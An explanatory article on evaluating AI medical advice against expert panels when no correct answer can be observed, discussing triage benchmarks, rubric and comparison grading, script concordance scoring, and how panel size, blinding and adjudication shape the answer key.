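# Grading AI against expert consensus when no correct answer can be observed

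## Why graders turn to experts when no correct answer can be observed

Evaluators can grade an AI system against expert consensus when nobody can look up or check the correct answers. They ask qualified professionals what a good answer would contain, then score the system by how well its answers match. Most of the evidence on how well this works comes from medicine, where researchers relied on panels of doctors for decades before anyone tested a chatbot.

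### A question about chest tightness

On a Saturday, a user tells a chatbot that their chest felt tight yesterday but feels fine today, and asks whether seeing a doctor can wait until Monday. HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of health conversations for grading language models, contains a similar message, which *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) reproduces. In that message, the user has brief chest pains that come and go, and wonders whether to blame stress or see a doctor.

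Suppose the chatbot replies that the user should get seen today. Published guidance helps only up to a point in judging that reply. NICE, which writes clinical guidelines for England's health service, covers the situation in *Recent-onset chest pain of suspected cardiac origin* (2010). Its recommendations apply when a clinician suspects an acute coronary syndrome, meaning a heart attack or the unstable angina that can precede one. If the last pain came 12 to 72 hours ago, the patient needs assessment the same day. If it came within the last 12 hours and no heart tracing is available, as is the case for anyone typing at home, the patient should go to hospital as an emergency. The right reply therefore depends on whether the tightness came on Friday afternoon or at Friday midnight, and the user did not give the hour. The user also did not say how long the tightness lasted or whether sweating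 or nausea came with it, details a doctor would use to decide whether to suspect the heart at all.

Waiting to see what happens to the user does not settle it either. The outcome arrives late, and the people grading the chatbot usually never learn it. Even researchers inside a health service struggle to collect outcomes. Manten, Melessen and colleagues (2026), in *Marburg Heart Score and INTERCHEST score for telephone triage*, studied people who phoned a Dutch out-of-hours clinic with chest pain. Of 1,254 eligible callers, they obtained complete answers and six-week outcomes for 280. Thirteen of these had an acute coronary syndrome. Thirty-six had a major event of some kind, a category that covers death and any urgent condition behind the pain that needed hospital treatment. (The 280 had riskier symptoms than the callers left out, so the rates among all callers were probably lower.)

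A chatbot that told all 280 people to wait would have been terrible, even though 244 of them would have had no major event. A user can also follow careful advice and still die. Whichever advice the user follows, nobody observes what the other advice would have led to.

### The parts of an expert-graded test

Evaluators therefore turn to people who handle such questions for a living, and use their judgments to build a *reference standard*, the answer key for grading the system, whether or not the key is true. Medicine defines the term more strictly, as "the best available method for establishing the presence or absence of the target condition", a definition Mermel (2021) repeats in *Evaluation of artificial intelligence on a reference standard based on subjective interpretation*. Mermel adds that researchers whose answer key falls short of this definition should report agreement with the key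 rather than accuracy, a rule chatbot evaluators often ignore.

An *expert panel* is the group of qualified people whose judgments make up the reference standard. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* describes a recent test of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health product, in which three physicians used guidelines from 56 medical societies to set the correct urgency for each of 60 scenarios. The researchers ran every scenario in 16 variations, for a total of 960 conversations. They found that the product under-triaged more than half of the emergencies, advising less urgent care than the physicians thought necessary.

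Panel members disagree, so most designs include *adjudication*, in which discussion or a further expert settles the split cases. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), nine physicians shared the work of marking model answers right or wrong, and a simple majority decided each grade. When an answer had no majority, a tenth physician also rated it and the researchers recounted the votes.

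Short answers can be marked right or wrong, but for a longer reply, experts write a *rubric*, a list of weighted *criteria*, each of which the reply either meets or does not. A rubric for the chest-tightness message might award points for advising assessment the same day and for asking when the tightness ended, and deduct points for assuring the user that stress was the cause. Because a test can produce thousands of replies, evaluators often use a *model grader*, a language model that decides whether each reply meets each criterion.

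### Hidden facts and judgment questions

The question of whether the user had a heart attack on Friday has a correct answer. Under the definition that NICE adopts, a heart attack requires a rise or fall in troponin, a protein that injured heart muscle releases into the blood, with at least one value above a set threshold. It also requires one further sign, such as symptoms of poor blood supply or a change in the heart tracing. Experts drew up that definition and could have set a different threshold, but their opinion doesn't determine whether the user's heart met it. If nobody draws blood in time, the answer remains a *hidden fact*, meaning one that exists but has not been observed.

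Expert consensus is evidence about a fact that can't be observed, but even a unanimous panel can be wrong. For example, *A Novel Host-Proteome Signature for Distinguishing between Acute Bacterial and Viral Infections* based its reference standard on three physicians per patient, who labelled each infection without seeing one another's labels or the result of the new blood test under study. Two matching labels decided the diagnosis, though the physicians who agreed could still be wrong about which microbe the patient was carrying.

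How firmly the reply should urge the emergency room is a *judgment question*, one whose best answer depends partly on values or professional outlook. Complete outcome data would help answer it but wouldn't settle it, as the Dutch callers illustrate. The clinic's existing phone protocol gave high urgency to 35 of the 36 people who had a major event. The Marburg Heart Score, a five-item checklist, caught 32 of them at the cut-off of two points, but it also flagged 20 fewer people who turned out to have nothing serious (176 against 196). Outcome data can't settle whether sparing 20 people an urgent visit justifies missing three more emergencies. Doctors answer such questions partly by temperament. According to *Managing chest pain patients in general practice*, general practitioners who are anxious about missing severe disease refer more patients, and they find that guidelines only partly resolve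 the dilemma.

People disagree about how much a panel's consensus is worth on a judgment question. On one view, consensus partly makes the answer right. No instrument measures how firm advice should be, and "good medical advice" may simply mean advice that competent, informed and accountable practitioners would endorse. Courts in many countries judge negligence in roughly this way, by asking what a reasonable colleague would have done. According to Mermel, professional opinion also determines what counts as a reference standard. If this view is correct, a chatbot that departs from a well-run panel's consensus has made a mistake, not just an unusual choice.

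The opposing view is that consensus records only professional custom. The oncologist Vinay Prasad, in *The war between OpenAI, Gemini, ChatGPT, for the most accurate responses*, argues that many and perhaps most medical questions have no canonical right answer, just many wrong answers and a shorter list of defensible ones. Six other doctors might vote differently from the six on the panel, and so might the same six a year later. Prasad concludes that letting doctors pick the best answer "moves us nowhere", but his argument doesn't support a conclusion that strong. If many answers are plainly wrong, a panel can still catch those, even if its ranking of the defensible ones means little.

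Chest pain offers better support for the view that shared practice makes an answer right, because telephone services give it a near-uniform emergency response. But NICE notes that this response has considerable economic, social and human cost, and its committee asked for research into whether it is always appropriate. The committee would have had no reason to ask if shared practice made the response right. A defender of consensus can reply that the right answer depends on the considered judgment of informed professionals, not on the habits of telephone services. This version of the view seems stronger, but it requires the evaluator to show more. A majority vote alone does not show that the panel considered the question carefully, or that it gave weight to patients' preferences, as NICE tells clinicians to do. Patients are not on the panel to express those preferences themselves.

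Experts often split in this way. Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AcuityBench*, collected health messages and asked how urgently each writer needed care, on four levels from monitoring at home to going to the emergency department now. Twenty emergency physicians took part, five to a case. Opinion on 217 of the 667 cases stayed too divided for a single answer. A physician who then reviewed 20 of the most divided cases agreed with the panel's middle rating in only six. The researchers concluded that the disagreement came more often from resolving the same clinical question differently than from missing what was uncertain. Giving experts more shared evidence may not help much either. *Decide less, communicate more* (2025) reports low agreement among five experts who judged the same five medical claims from the same abstracts, though that is a very small sample.

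This distinction changes how one reads the ChatGPT Health result. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) re-analysed the released data and found that the emergency failure rate, 33 of 64 replies, was based on only four scenarios. Two versions of one asthma case accounted for 28 of the 33 failures. The panel had labelled that case an emergency, but the clinician who audited the re-analysis disagreed. If the urgency of the case is a matter of judgment rather than a hidden fact, neither side has to be mistaken, and much of the failure rate measures a disagreement among doctors in which the chatbot's answer matched one side. One dissenting clinician does not overturn a panel of three, but the original percentage does not show that there was a disagreement.

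### When an observable outcome should replace the panel

If evaluators can reasonably observe a hidden fact, they should grade against it instead of an expert panel's judgment. A pathologist's examination of a biopsy is a better answer key than a vote among radiologists on whether the scan showed cancer. Likewise, a laboratory test that identifies the infection, or follow-up long enough to reveal what was wrong, is better than a panel's opinion.

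The Dutch phone protocol for chest pain shows how grading against expert consensus can go wrong. The protocol was based on expert consensus, and clinics adopted it before anyone had validated it. *Evaluation of the Marburg Heart Score and INTERCHEST score* (Manten, De Clercq and colleagues, 2022) later compared its ratings with what happened to 1,433 patients within six weeks. The protocol rated 886 patients as urgent, of whom 691 had no major event, and gave low urgency to 40 of the 235 patients who had one. INTERCHEST, a six-item score, would have made 234 fewer urgent referrals and missed 43 major events instead of 40. A chatbot graded against the protocol would have lost marks for departing from it, even where the chatbot's ratings better matched what happened to patients.

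In the group's 2026 study, the simple scores and the protocol performed about equally, so the case against this particular consensus is weaker than the first figures suggest. But researchers needed outcome data to find that out. The protocol changed in October 2024 to include parts of a prediction rule based on symptoms.

Routine records can let such checks cover many cases. *Safety and accuracy of digitally supported primary and secondary urgent care* (Sexton, Grimley and colleagues, 2025) compared triage decisions on 98,946 calls in England with emergency department visits and hospital admissions over the next 24 hours. Admission is more independent of the triage decision, because a hospital doctor decides it after an examination, whereas people visit an emergency department partly because someone on the phone told them to.

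Outcomes also mislead when they are recorded for only some patients. Doctors order tests for people who already look ill, so illness among the rest can go unrecorded. A sensible approach is to use the outcome where it exists, use an expert panel elsewhere, and check the panel against the outcome in patients who have both. Researchers have seldom done this. *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research* (Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues, 2013) reviewed 81 studies and found ten that compared the panel's diagnosis with another method, which was clinical follow-up in four of them.

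### From diagnostic research to chatbots

The studies in that review date from 1990 to 2012, and most of them aimed to measure the accuracy of a diagnostic test. Researchers doing this need to know who has the disease, but for most conditions no single error-free test exists. Thirty of the 81 studies were about psychiatric disorders, half of which were about dementia, and 17 were about the heart and circulation. Typically, two or three specialists read a paper summary of the patient's history, examination and test results and agreed on a diagnosis.

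Instead of using an expert panel, researchers could use a composite reference standard, which combines several test results by a fixed rule, or latent class analysis, which estimates each patient's probability of disease from the pattern of results. Both are easier to reproduce than a panel. Bertens and colleagues still considered panels acceptable where no single good test existed, because experts can interpret each result in light of the others, much as a clinician does. Nearly all of this work concerned facts that existed but could not be observed directly, such as whether a patient had a disease.

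Early medical tests of language models needed no expert panel because they used multiple-choice questions from licensing exams, which came with answers. Once leading models answered most of these questions correctly, the scores no longer distinguished one system from another. The format also didn't test the prose replies that users read. On 527 clear cases, Linzmayer and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.7 chose the right level of urgency 85% of the time when it had to pick one of four options. When it replied in ordinary prose, a model grader judged that 72% of its replies conveyed the right level, and the share of answers that were not urgent enough rose from 7% to 26%.

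Some of that drop may come from how the replies were marked. Fraile Navarro and colleagues found that 60% of free-text replies in their own tests made the advice conditional, for example telling the patient to go to the emergency department if a glucose reading came back high. A grader has to assign a single level to such a plan. A reply to the chest-tightness user might also say to get seen today and to call an ambulance if the tightness returns. An examination key has no entry for that reply, so someone with clinical training has to decide what it should contain, how prominent the warning should be and how much to mark it down for failing to ask a question, and most of those decisions require judgment.

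## Choosing what the experts are asked to produce

Suppose ten doctors agree to help grade replies to the user with chest tightness. The evaluator could ask each of them to answer "today" or "Monday", to rate forty things a chatbot might recommend, or to pick the better of two chatbots' replies. Each request produces a different answer key, and a system that does well against one can do badly against another.

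### One label per case

A single label takes the least work to collect and grade. A doctor can choose an urgency level for a short message in a minute or so, and if the chatbot also has to pick a level, a few lines of code can mark its answers. The score is also easy to understand, because it is the share of cases on which the chatbot chose the panel's label.

That score covers only the chatbot's final conclusion. Researchers at Mass General Brigham, a hospital system in Boston, took 21 language models through 29 standard patient cases in stages. According to Medical Economics, the models named the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time when given all the information. But more than 80% of the time they failed to give an adequate differential diagnosis, the list of conditions a doctor should still be considering. The models "struggle at the open-ended start of a case", according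 to a quotation the hospital system released. The best performers were GPT-5 and Grok 4, so later models may do better. Still, the chest-tightness user is at that stage, and an answer key made of final diagnoses would not have revealed the problem.

A label also leaves out disagreement among the experts. If six doctors write "today" and four write "emergency department now", the answer key becomes "today". A chatbot that sends the user to the emergency department then scores zero, the same as one that recommends a home remedy, which none of the doctors chose.

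### A rating for every action

Experts can instead judge each action that someone might take in a case. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark this way at Stanford and Harvard, described in *First, do NOHARM*. They started from 4,356 electronic consultations, in which a primary care doctor writes to a specialist for advice about a patient. From these they prepared 100 cases, ten in each of ten specialties, changing incidental details to hide the patients' identities. They used eight language models to generate both sensible and harmful actions for each case, then merged duplicates, leaving 4,249 actions, or about 42 per case. Three physicians from a panel of 29 independently rated each action, producing 12,747 ratings.

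On the scale of 1 to 9, a 9 means that omitting the action could cause severe harm, and a 1 means that doing it could. Ratings of 8 and 2 indicate moderate harm, 7 and 3 mild harm, and 4 to 6 an uncertain balance of benefit and harm. For the chest-tightness user, "get assessed today" might earn a 9, "keep a diary of symptoms" a 5, and "go for a hard run to test your heart" a 1. A model grader matches each free-text reply to the list. Omitting an action rated 7 or higher is an error of omission, and recommending one rated 3 or lower is an error of commission. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe.

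The 2026 revision of the study focuses on 20 recent language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before answering. The systems made potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, and the clinical tools had the lowest rates. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. For comparison, Wu and colleagues scored an imaginary system that recommends nothing. It had the potential for severe harm in only 37% of cases, because in the rest the panel had not unanimously rated any omission as severe. The weakest system's 24.6% is therefore worse than it first looks, since it should be compared with that 37%.

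Neither a single label nor a comparison of two replies would have counted those omissions. But part of the figure comes from strict marking, because the model grader often recorded an omission when a reply implied an action without stating it. Many of the missing actions concerned counselling and follow-up, which one doctor writing to another might take for granted. General-purpose models also did better when the prompt asked for completeness. So the error rates describe what could happen if someone treated the reply as a full consultation and did only what it said. That standard is harsh for advice to a physician but fairer for the chest-tightness user, who can't be expected to fill in a missing instruction to call an ambulance if the tightness comes back.

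Wu and colleagues report that physicians were concordant on 95.5% of the actions that counted as appropriate or inappropriate. They define three ratings as concordant if they fall within two points of one another, so ratings of 7, 8 and 9 pass even though one physician expects mild harm from an omission and another expects severe harm. On 84% of actions, though, the ratings were identical or nearly so, and the unanimity rule keeps the remaining disputes out of the severe category. The headline score weights severe errors 24 times as heavily as mild ones. The researchers chose that ratio because it kept the ranking of models stable, so it doesn't measure how much worse the physicians thought severe harm was.

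This approach takes a lot of expert time, about 127 ratings per case, but the ratings can be reused. Wu and colleagues scored 101 generalist physicians against the same ratings. The physicians' plans were better when they had access to GPT-5.4 than when they used conventional resources. Even with GPT-5.4, their plans scored lower than those of leading models working alone, partly because the physicians left out good suggestions that GPT-5.4 had made.

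A list of actions has gaps of its own. The score for avoiding bad advice counts only recommendations that match something on the list, so a dangerous idea that none of the eight models proposed would not lower the score. The list also omits tone and emphasis, so a reply that says "get assessed today" in its first line earns the same credit as one that says it after six paragraphs about stress.

### Two answers side by side

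In a comparison, the evaluator shows an expert two pieces of work without saying who produced them and asks which is better. The expert judges each reply as a whole, including its emphasis. For the chest-tightness message, one reply might say in two lines to get checked today, while the other asks when the tightness ended and explains what to do depending on the answer. Doctors who would disagree about the exact urgency might still agree on which reply they would prefer a patient to receive.

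*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a study from OpenAI, used comparisons to test models on professional work in 44 occupations, including nursing and film editing. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote tasks based on their own jobs and supplied the finished work, such as a legal document or a slide deck. For a public set of 220 tasks, others in the same occupation compared that work with a model's version. The researchers gave each judgment a score $H$ of 1 if the grader preferred the model's work, 0 if the human's, and 0.5 for a tie. The agreement between two graders is the average of $1 - |H_1 - H_2|$, which came to 71%. Two graders who each picked a winner by coin toss would agree 50% of the time.

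Scores on GDPval have risen quickly. In the 2025 paper, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons with the human professionals. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (April 2026) reported 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Because these percentages include ties, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks benchmarks, also lists outright wins. OpenAI published no GDPval score when it launched GPT-6 Astra in September, an omission that TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* called odd.

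Once models win most of their comparisons with a human, evaluators can learn more by comparing them with one another. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* does this on the same tasks and converts the results into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. In its late-2026 standings, Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1866 points, ahead of Meta's Muse Wonder Full on 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro on 1856. The margins of error are around 25 points, so the three are effectively tied. These ratings rank the models against one another but don't show whether any of them can produce work that a professional would accept.

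A win rate also gives every loss the same weight. Patwardhan and colleagues asked additional experts to review tasks on which GPT-5 had lost to the human. In about 3% of the ratings, the experts judged the model's work catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, and in about another 26% they judged it unfit for use. In 23% they thought the model's version was better than the human's. Most of the remaining ratings were for work that was acceptable but weaker than the human's. If the chest-tightness chatbot loses one comparison in ten, the evaluator needs to know whether its answers were just worded less well or were dangerous, such as telling someone with a heart attack to rest.

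Appearance can also influence the result. Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on formatting and layout, whereas GPT-5 was stronger on accuracy. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025), Claude's win rate was 48% on PowerPoint files but only 14% on plain text. The occupations that need slides differ from those that need text, so this gap does not isolate the effect of good design on graders. Graders could also sometimes guess which model they were reading, because OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

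Comparisons become expensive because each new model requires a new set. A grader seeing a task for the first time took 109 minutes on average, which Patwardhan and colleagues valued at $86. They collected nine comparisons per task for each model, or 1,980 across the 220 tasks. At $86 each, the comparisons would cost about $170,000 per model, though graders probably worked faster on tasks they had already seen.

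The choice of questions matters as much as the choice of graders. In June 2026, Vishwanath and colleagues at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, published a study in *Nature Medicine* that compared three general-purpose models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) with two specialised clinical tools (OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI). The study used 500 exam questions, 500 HealthBench items and 100 real questions, for which 12 clinicians reviewed the answers without knowing which system had written them. The general-purpose models did better than the clinical tools. In a larger comparison, *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), 149 physicians judged answers to 620 questions that doctors had asked OpenEvidence.

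*OpenEvidence vs ChatGPT and the Frontier Models*, a blog post by the vendor iatroX, discusses two 2026 studies that reached opposite conclusions about such tools. It attributes part of the conflict to where the questions came from. The NYU questions, for instance, were ones that physicians had already chosen to ask a general-purpose model. People learn what a tool is good at and bring it suitable questions, so questions collected from users of either kind of system could favor that system.

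The NYU result also conflicts with Wu and colleagues' finding that the clinical tools performed better. The two teams tested different versions of the models on different cases. Their grading methods also rewarded different things, since a key made of rated actions favours thoroughness, while a clinician reading two answers may prefer the clearer one. How the questions are submitted can matter too. Wu and colleagues found that clinical products scored lower when people typed in the cases than when software submitted them, although the two sets of tests took place on different dates. Neither study alone settles which kind of system a hospital should buy.

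### The whole spread of opinion

Medical educators have a test that keeps the experts' disagreement instead of voting it away. The *script concordance test* presents a short case and a possible diagnosis or plan, then adds a piece of information. The person taking the test says how the new information changes the likelihood of the diagnosis or the merit of the plan, usually on a five-point scale from −2 to +2. An answer earns credit in proportion to the number of experts who chose it:

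$$\text{credit} = \frac{\text{experts who chose this answer}}{\text{experts who chose the most popular answer}}$$

Suppose the hypothesis is that the user's chest tightness came from the heart, and the new information is that the user's father had a heart attack at 70. Six of the ten experts think this makes a heart problem somewhat more likely (+1), three think it changes nothing (0), and one thinks it makes one much more likely (+2). Each answer's score is the number of experts who chose it divided by the number who chose the most popular answer. An answer of +1 therefore earns 1 point (6/6), an answer of 0 earns 0.5 (3/6), an answer of +2 earns 0.17 (1/6), and the two negative answers earn nothing. A doctor who chose answers in the same proportions as the panel would average about 0.77, so even a good clinician shouldn't expect a perfect score.

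McCoy and colleagues applied the test to language models in 2025. PC Med Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?* describes their benchmark as 750 questions from ten international datasets, covering several specialties. The models often scored below senior residents, who are doctors near the end of specialist training. AusDoc's *AI can’t beat doctors at this clinical reasoning test* attributes this to overconfidence. According to ICT&health, McCoy concluded that the models misjudged uncertainty, gave too much weight to trivial details and failed to revise their conclusions when the facts changed. An earlier version of the work, *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, found that o1-preview, a model built to reason at length, scored below GPT-4o despite doing better on other medical tests. Developers have since replaced all these models, so the scores are a poor guide to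 current systems' abilities.

Lineberry and colleagues had objected in 2013 that this scoring method can reward the wrong behaviour. Suppose a second question adds that pressing on the chest brings the pain back, which points the other way, and six experts answer "somewhat less likely", three "no change" and one "much less likely". Someone who chooses "no change" without reading either case earns 0.5 on each question, while someone who works out the right direction both times but overstates it earns 0.17 on each.

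The method can also give full credit to contradictory answers. If five experts think a finding makes heart disease more likely and five think it makes the disease less likely, both answers earn 1. Half of the panel is wrong in this case, because whether a finding is more common in people with heart disease is a matter of fact. Giving both answers full credit may be reasonable when the question is one of judgment.

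Defenders of the test can answer some of these criticisms well. Overstating a weak clue is a fault in a doctor, so it may deserve a low mark. Someone who always answers "no change" scores 0.5, well below the 0.77 of a typical panel member. Test writers can include more questions on which most experts choose an end of the scale, where "no change" earns little, and drop those on which experts choose opposite sides. These replies work for a well-balanced test, but the evaluator still has to show that the test is balanced. The simplest way is to publish the score for answering "no change" to every question.

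Without that figure, the language models' results are hard to interpret. An overconfident model tends to choose the ends of the scale. If its developer trained it to answer closer to the middle, its score could rise without the model understanding the cases any better.

### A list of criteria

A rubric can cover much of what the other forms leave out. For the chest-tightness message, it can award points for opening with the most urgent advice, or for explaining that advice in words a frightened person would understand. Experts have to write criteria for each question, or at least each type of question, but they can then grade any number of systems without reading every reply themselves.

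A total score can still hide a serious failure. Suppose a reply earns five points for recommending same-day assessment and one point for each of six smaller criteria, such as a sympathetic tone and a mention of common causes. A warm, informative reply that tells the user to wait until Monday could score six out of eleven, while one that says only "get seen today" would score five. Rubric writers can prevent this by deducting points for dangerous advice or failing any reply that misses a critical criterion, but these rules cover only the dangers they anticipated.

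### Matching the form to the purpose

An evaluator can combine these forms, for example by using comparisons to find the better of two chatbots and then using rated actions to check that that chatbot is safe.

| What the evaluator wants to know | What to ask the experts for | What the result can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Does the system reach the accepted conclusion? | One label per case | Poor reasoning on the way, and disagreement among the experts |
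| Could its advice cause harm, including by leaving something out? | A rating of every action | Harmful actions missing from the list, and poor emphasis |
| Which of two systems do professionals prefer? | A blinded comparison | How bad the losses are, and the influence of style |
| Does it weigh uncertain evidence as experts do? | The panel's whole spread of opinion | Credit earned by hedging, and errors the experts share |
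| Do long replies from many systems contain what they should? | A rubric | Anything the criteria leave out, and critical failures inside a good total |

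## Selecting a panel and resolving its disagreements

The ten doctors who labelled the chest-tightness message split six to four between "today" and "emergency department now". The evaluator who recruited them had influenced that split by inviting ten doctors instead of three, picking their specialties and deciding what to tell them about the user. The evaluator must now turn the split into an answer key. A few medical researchers have measured how much each of these choices matters. Most of their measurements come from X-rays and eye photographs, which many doctors can read separately.

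### How many experts

*Expert panel as reference standard procedure in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2025) reviewed 318 studies published between 2012 and 2022. Of these, 13% did not report the size of their panel. Among the rest, 29% had two or fewer experts judge each patient, 55% had three or four, and 16% had five or more. Researchers were testing software such as an AI system in 31% of the 318 studies, so these figures partly describe how people already evaluate AI.

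The usual argument for asking more than one expert is arithmetical. Suppose three experts answer a yes-or-no question, each is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent, so that one expert's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. All three are right with probability $0.8^3 = 0.512$, and exactly two are right with probability $3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2 = 0.384$. The majority is therefore right 89.6% of the time:

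$$0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896$$

With five such experts the figure rises to 94.2%, and with nine to 98.0%.

This gain disappears if the experts all misjudge the same cases. If three experts are wrong on the same 20% of cases, their majority is right 80% of the time, and adding a hundred more experts like them would not improve it. A *shared error* is a mistake that panel members make together, so voting doesn't remove it. Even a modest number of shared errors limits a panel. Suppose the experts are all wrong on the same 10% of cases and err independently on the rest, and each is right 80% of the time overall. A majority of three is then right 86.9% of the time, and no panel of any size can exceed 90%.

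*Effects of Expert-Determined Reference Standards in Evaluating the Diagnostic Performance* (Huh, Lee and colleagues, 2023) measured how panel size affects accuracy on cases with known answers. The chest X-rays came from 50 patients with pathologist-confirmed lung cancer and 50 people with normal CT scans. Ten chest radiologists read all 100 independently, and the researchers computed the majority vote of every possible panel of three, five, seven or nine. On average, panels of three caught 65.3% of the cancers and panels of nine caught 68.0%. If the radiologists had been equally skilled and had erred independently, panels of nine would have caught about 74%. The larger panels did reduce false alarms, from 1.6% of the healthy X-rays to none.

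The X-rays themselves explain much of this. Eight of the 50 cancers were not visible on them, so a vote among radiologists could not have revealed those tumours. Bones, the heart or other structures obscured 23.

*Drivers of bias in diagnostic test accuracy estimates when using expert panels* (2025) reached a similar result by simulation. The researchers generated patients whose disease status they knew and gave each patient four imperfect test results. Simulated experts used these results to estimate the probability of disease, and the panel labelled each patient as having the disease or not by applying a cut-off to its combined estimate. Those labels were the answer key for judging a new test. The researchers ran 1,944 combinations of conditions, 1,000 times each, and found the same average error with two, three or ten experts.

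The quality of the experts' information mattered much more. The new test truly caught 80% of the sick patients. When the panel's four tests were each 80% accurate, grading against the panel's key gave an estimate between 60.1% and 77.4%, depending on the other conditions. When they were each 70% accurate, the estimate was between 48.5% and 73.4%. How common the disease was and the cut-off for calling a patient sick also made a large difference. A cut-off of 20% probability produced much larger errors in this estimate than a cut-off of 50%.

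The simulation probably understates the value of extra experts for some tasks, because its experts could disagree only about how to weigh the same four results, and none could notice something the others had overlooked. But the finding fits the chest-tightness message, since an eleventh doctor could not work out when the tightness ended either. An evaluator with money for five more doctors might do better to spend it on writing messages that include the missing details, or on a second set of cases in which the chatbot can ask for them.

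### Which experts

In their 2013 review of panels in diagnostic research, Bertens and colleagues found that 61% of the panels with reported specialties drew on more than one field, and one drew on six. But a quarter of the studies left out information about who was on the panel, and many called the members experts without giving their profession or years of experience. The reviewers recommend that the same people judge every case. If that is impractical, they recommend that every panel share one member or one specialty so that the standard doesn't drift between cases.

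A senior expert working alone can be less accurate than a panel vote. In the study by Huh and colleagues, the most experienced radiologist, with 18 years in the field, caught 70.2% of the cancers, about the same as a representative seven-member vote (68.8%), but raised false alarms on nearly 6% of the healthy X-rays, while the vote produced none.

For a hidden fact such as a tumour, the evaluator should recruit the people best able to detect it. For a judgment question, the choice of specialties can decide the answer. Suppose the six doctors who chose "today" were all general practitioners and the four who chose "emergency department now" were all emergency physicians. With two fewer general practitioners and two more emergency physicians, the same opinions would have produced the opposite answer key. Recruiting more of both doesn't avoid this problem. Reporting the votes by specialty would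 at least show readers that the majority depended on who was invited.

### What the panel may see

Experts who see the result of the test under study may rely on it in their diagnosis. The test is then partly graded against its own result, which can make it look more accurate than it is. This problem is known as *incorporation bias*. Among the 53 studies in the 2013 review that reported what they withheld, 23 hid the test result from the panel, but 21 gave the panel all the available patient data.

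Withholding the result has a drawback too. *METRIC (MREnterography or ulTRasound in Crohn’s disease)*, the protocol for a trial of bowel scans, notes that a panel without the scans may get the diagnosis wrong, which makes the answer key wrong. One solution is *staged unblinding*, in which the panel makes a diagnosis without the result, then sees it and decides again. The trial's planners judged this impractical for so many patients. *Eustachian tube dysfunction*, a study of ear tests, describes a compromise in which the panel saw only one of the test results, from a test that clinics already used routinely.

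The equivalent mistake with a chatbot is to show doctors its reply before they have written their own answer. The evaluator's decision is easier than the trial planners' was, because a chatbot's reply, unlike a bowel scan, contains no evidence about the patient beyond what was in the user's message. The reply might still remind the doctors of a diagnosis they had forgotten. To catch such cases, the evaluator can have the doctors answer first, read the reply and then revise, as long as someone keeps both versions.

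Panels can also learn what happened to the patient afterwards. *Symptom checkers* (2026), an article about apps that assess symptoms, recommends following up with users and letting a panel decide which action would have been appropriate in retrospect. But grading advice this way introduces hindsight. If the user turns out to have had a heart attack, "get seen today" looks negligent, even if nothing in the message justified an ambulance. The evaluator could therefore ask the panel twice, first with only the message and again after the follow-up. The first answer would be a fair standard for the chatbot, and the second would help show how good the panel's first answers were.

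### Answering alone, then settling the splits

According to *Expert panel as reference standard procedure in diagnostic accuracy studies*, experts judged each patient without conferring in 33% of studies and discussed every case in 27%. In 11%, they judged alone first, then met to discuss only the cases they disagreed on. In 8%, they judged alone and an additional expert settled disagreements. In the remaining 21%, the procedure was unclear.

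Reporting was no better in the older literature. Bertens and colleagues found 17 combinations of first reading, decision method and handling of disputes. In 83% of the studies, at least one key piece of information about the panel was missing. Many described the result only as a "consensus diagnosis", which could mean a vote, a meeting or just that a panel existed.

There is a good case for having experts answer alone first, however their disagreements are later resolved. This stops the first or most senior speaker from setting everyone else's answer, and it means any later meeting only has to cover the disputed cases. It also leaves a record of the original votes, which is needed to calculate how far the experts agreed.

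A *majority vote* is the quickest way to settle a disagreement. It keeps the experts' judgments independent, but an expert who notices something the others missed can't point it out to them. If only one of three doctors sees a faint fracture, the panel's answer is "no fracture".

A *tie-breaking expert* decides only the disputed cases, which saves time. In *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence-assisted image analysis on the diagnostic accuracy*, the protocol for a study of fracture detection, two radiologists with more than ten years' experience each mark 500 X-rays. A third, senior radiologist rules on their disagreements, and any large discrepancies that remain go to a meeting. But the third radiologist never looks at a fracture that both of the others missed.

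*Discussion* lets a doctor who spotted a fracture show it to the others, but it also lets a confident doctor talk them out of a correct answer. *Delphi rounds* are meant to keep the exchange of reasons without the social pressure. Experts answer anonymously in writing, a coordinator sends everyone a summary of the answers and reasons, and the experts answer again. They stop when they reach a level of agreement fixed in advance, or after a set number of rounds. The summary still shows which view is in the minority, so experts may drift toward the larger group without having changed their minds.

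*Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) compared voting with discussion. Three retina specialists graded 1,813 usable photographs for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the back of the eye that can cause blindness. They then discussed every image they had graded differently until all three agreed. Their final grades showed moderate or worse disease in 210 images. Individually, the specialists had identified 74.4%, 74.6% and 82.1% of these, and by majority vote they had identified 88.1%. They identified the other 25 only through discussion, and the majority had originally recorded no disease in 22 of those.

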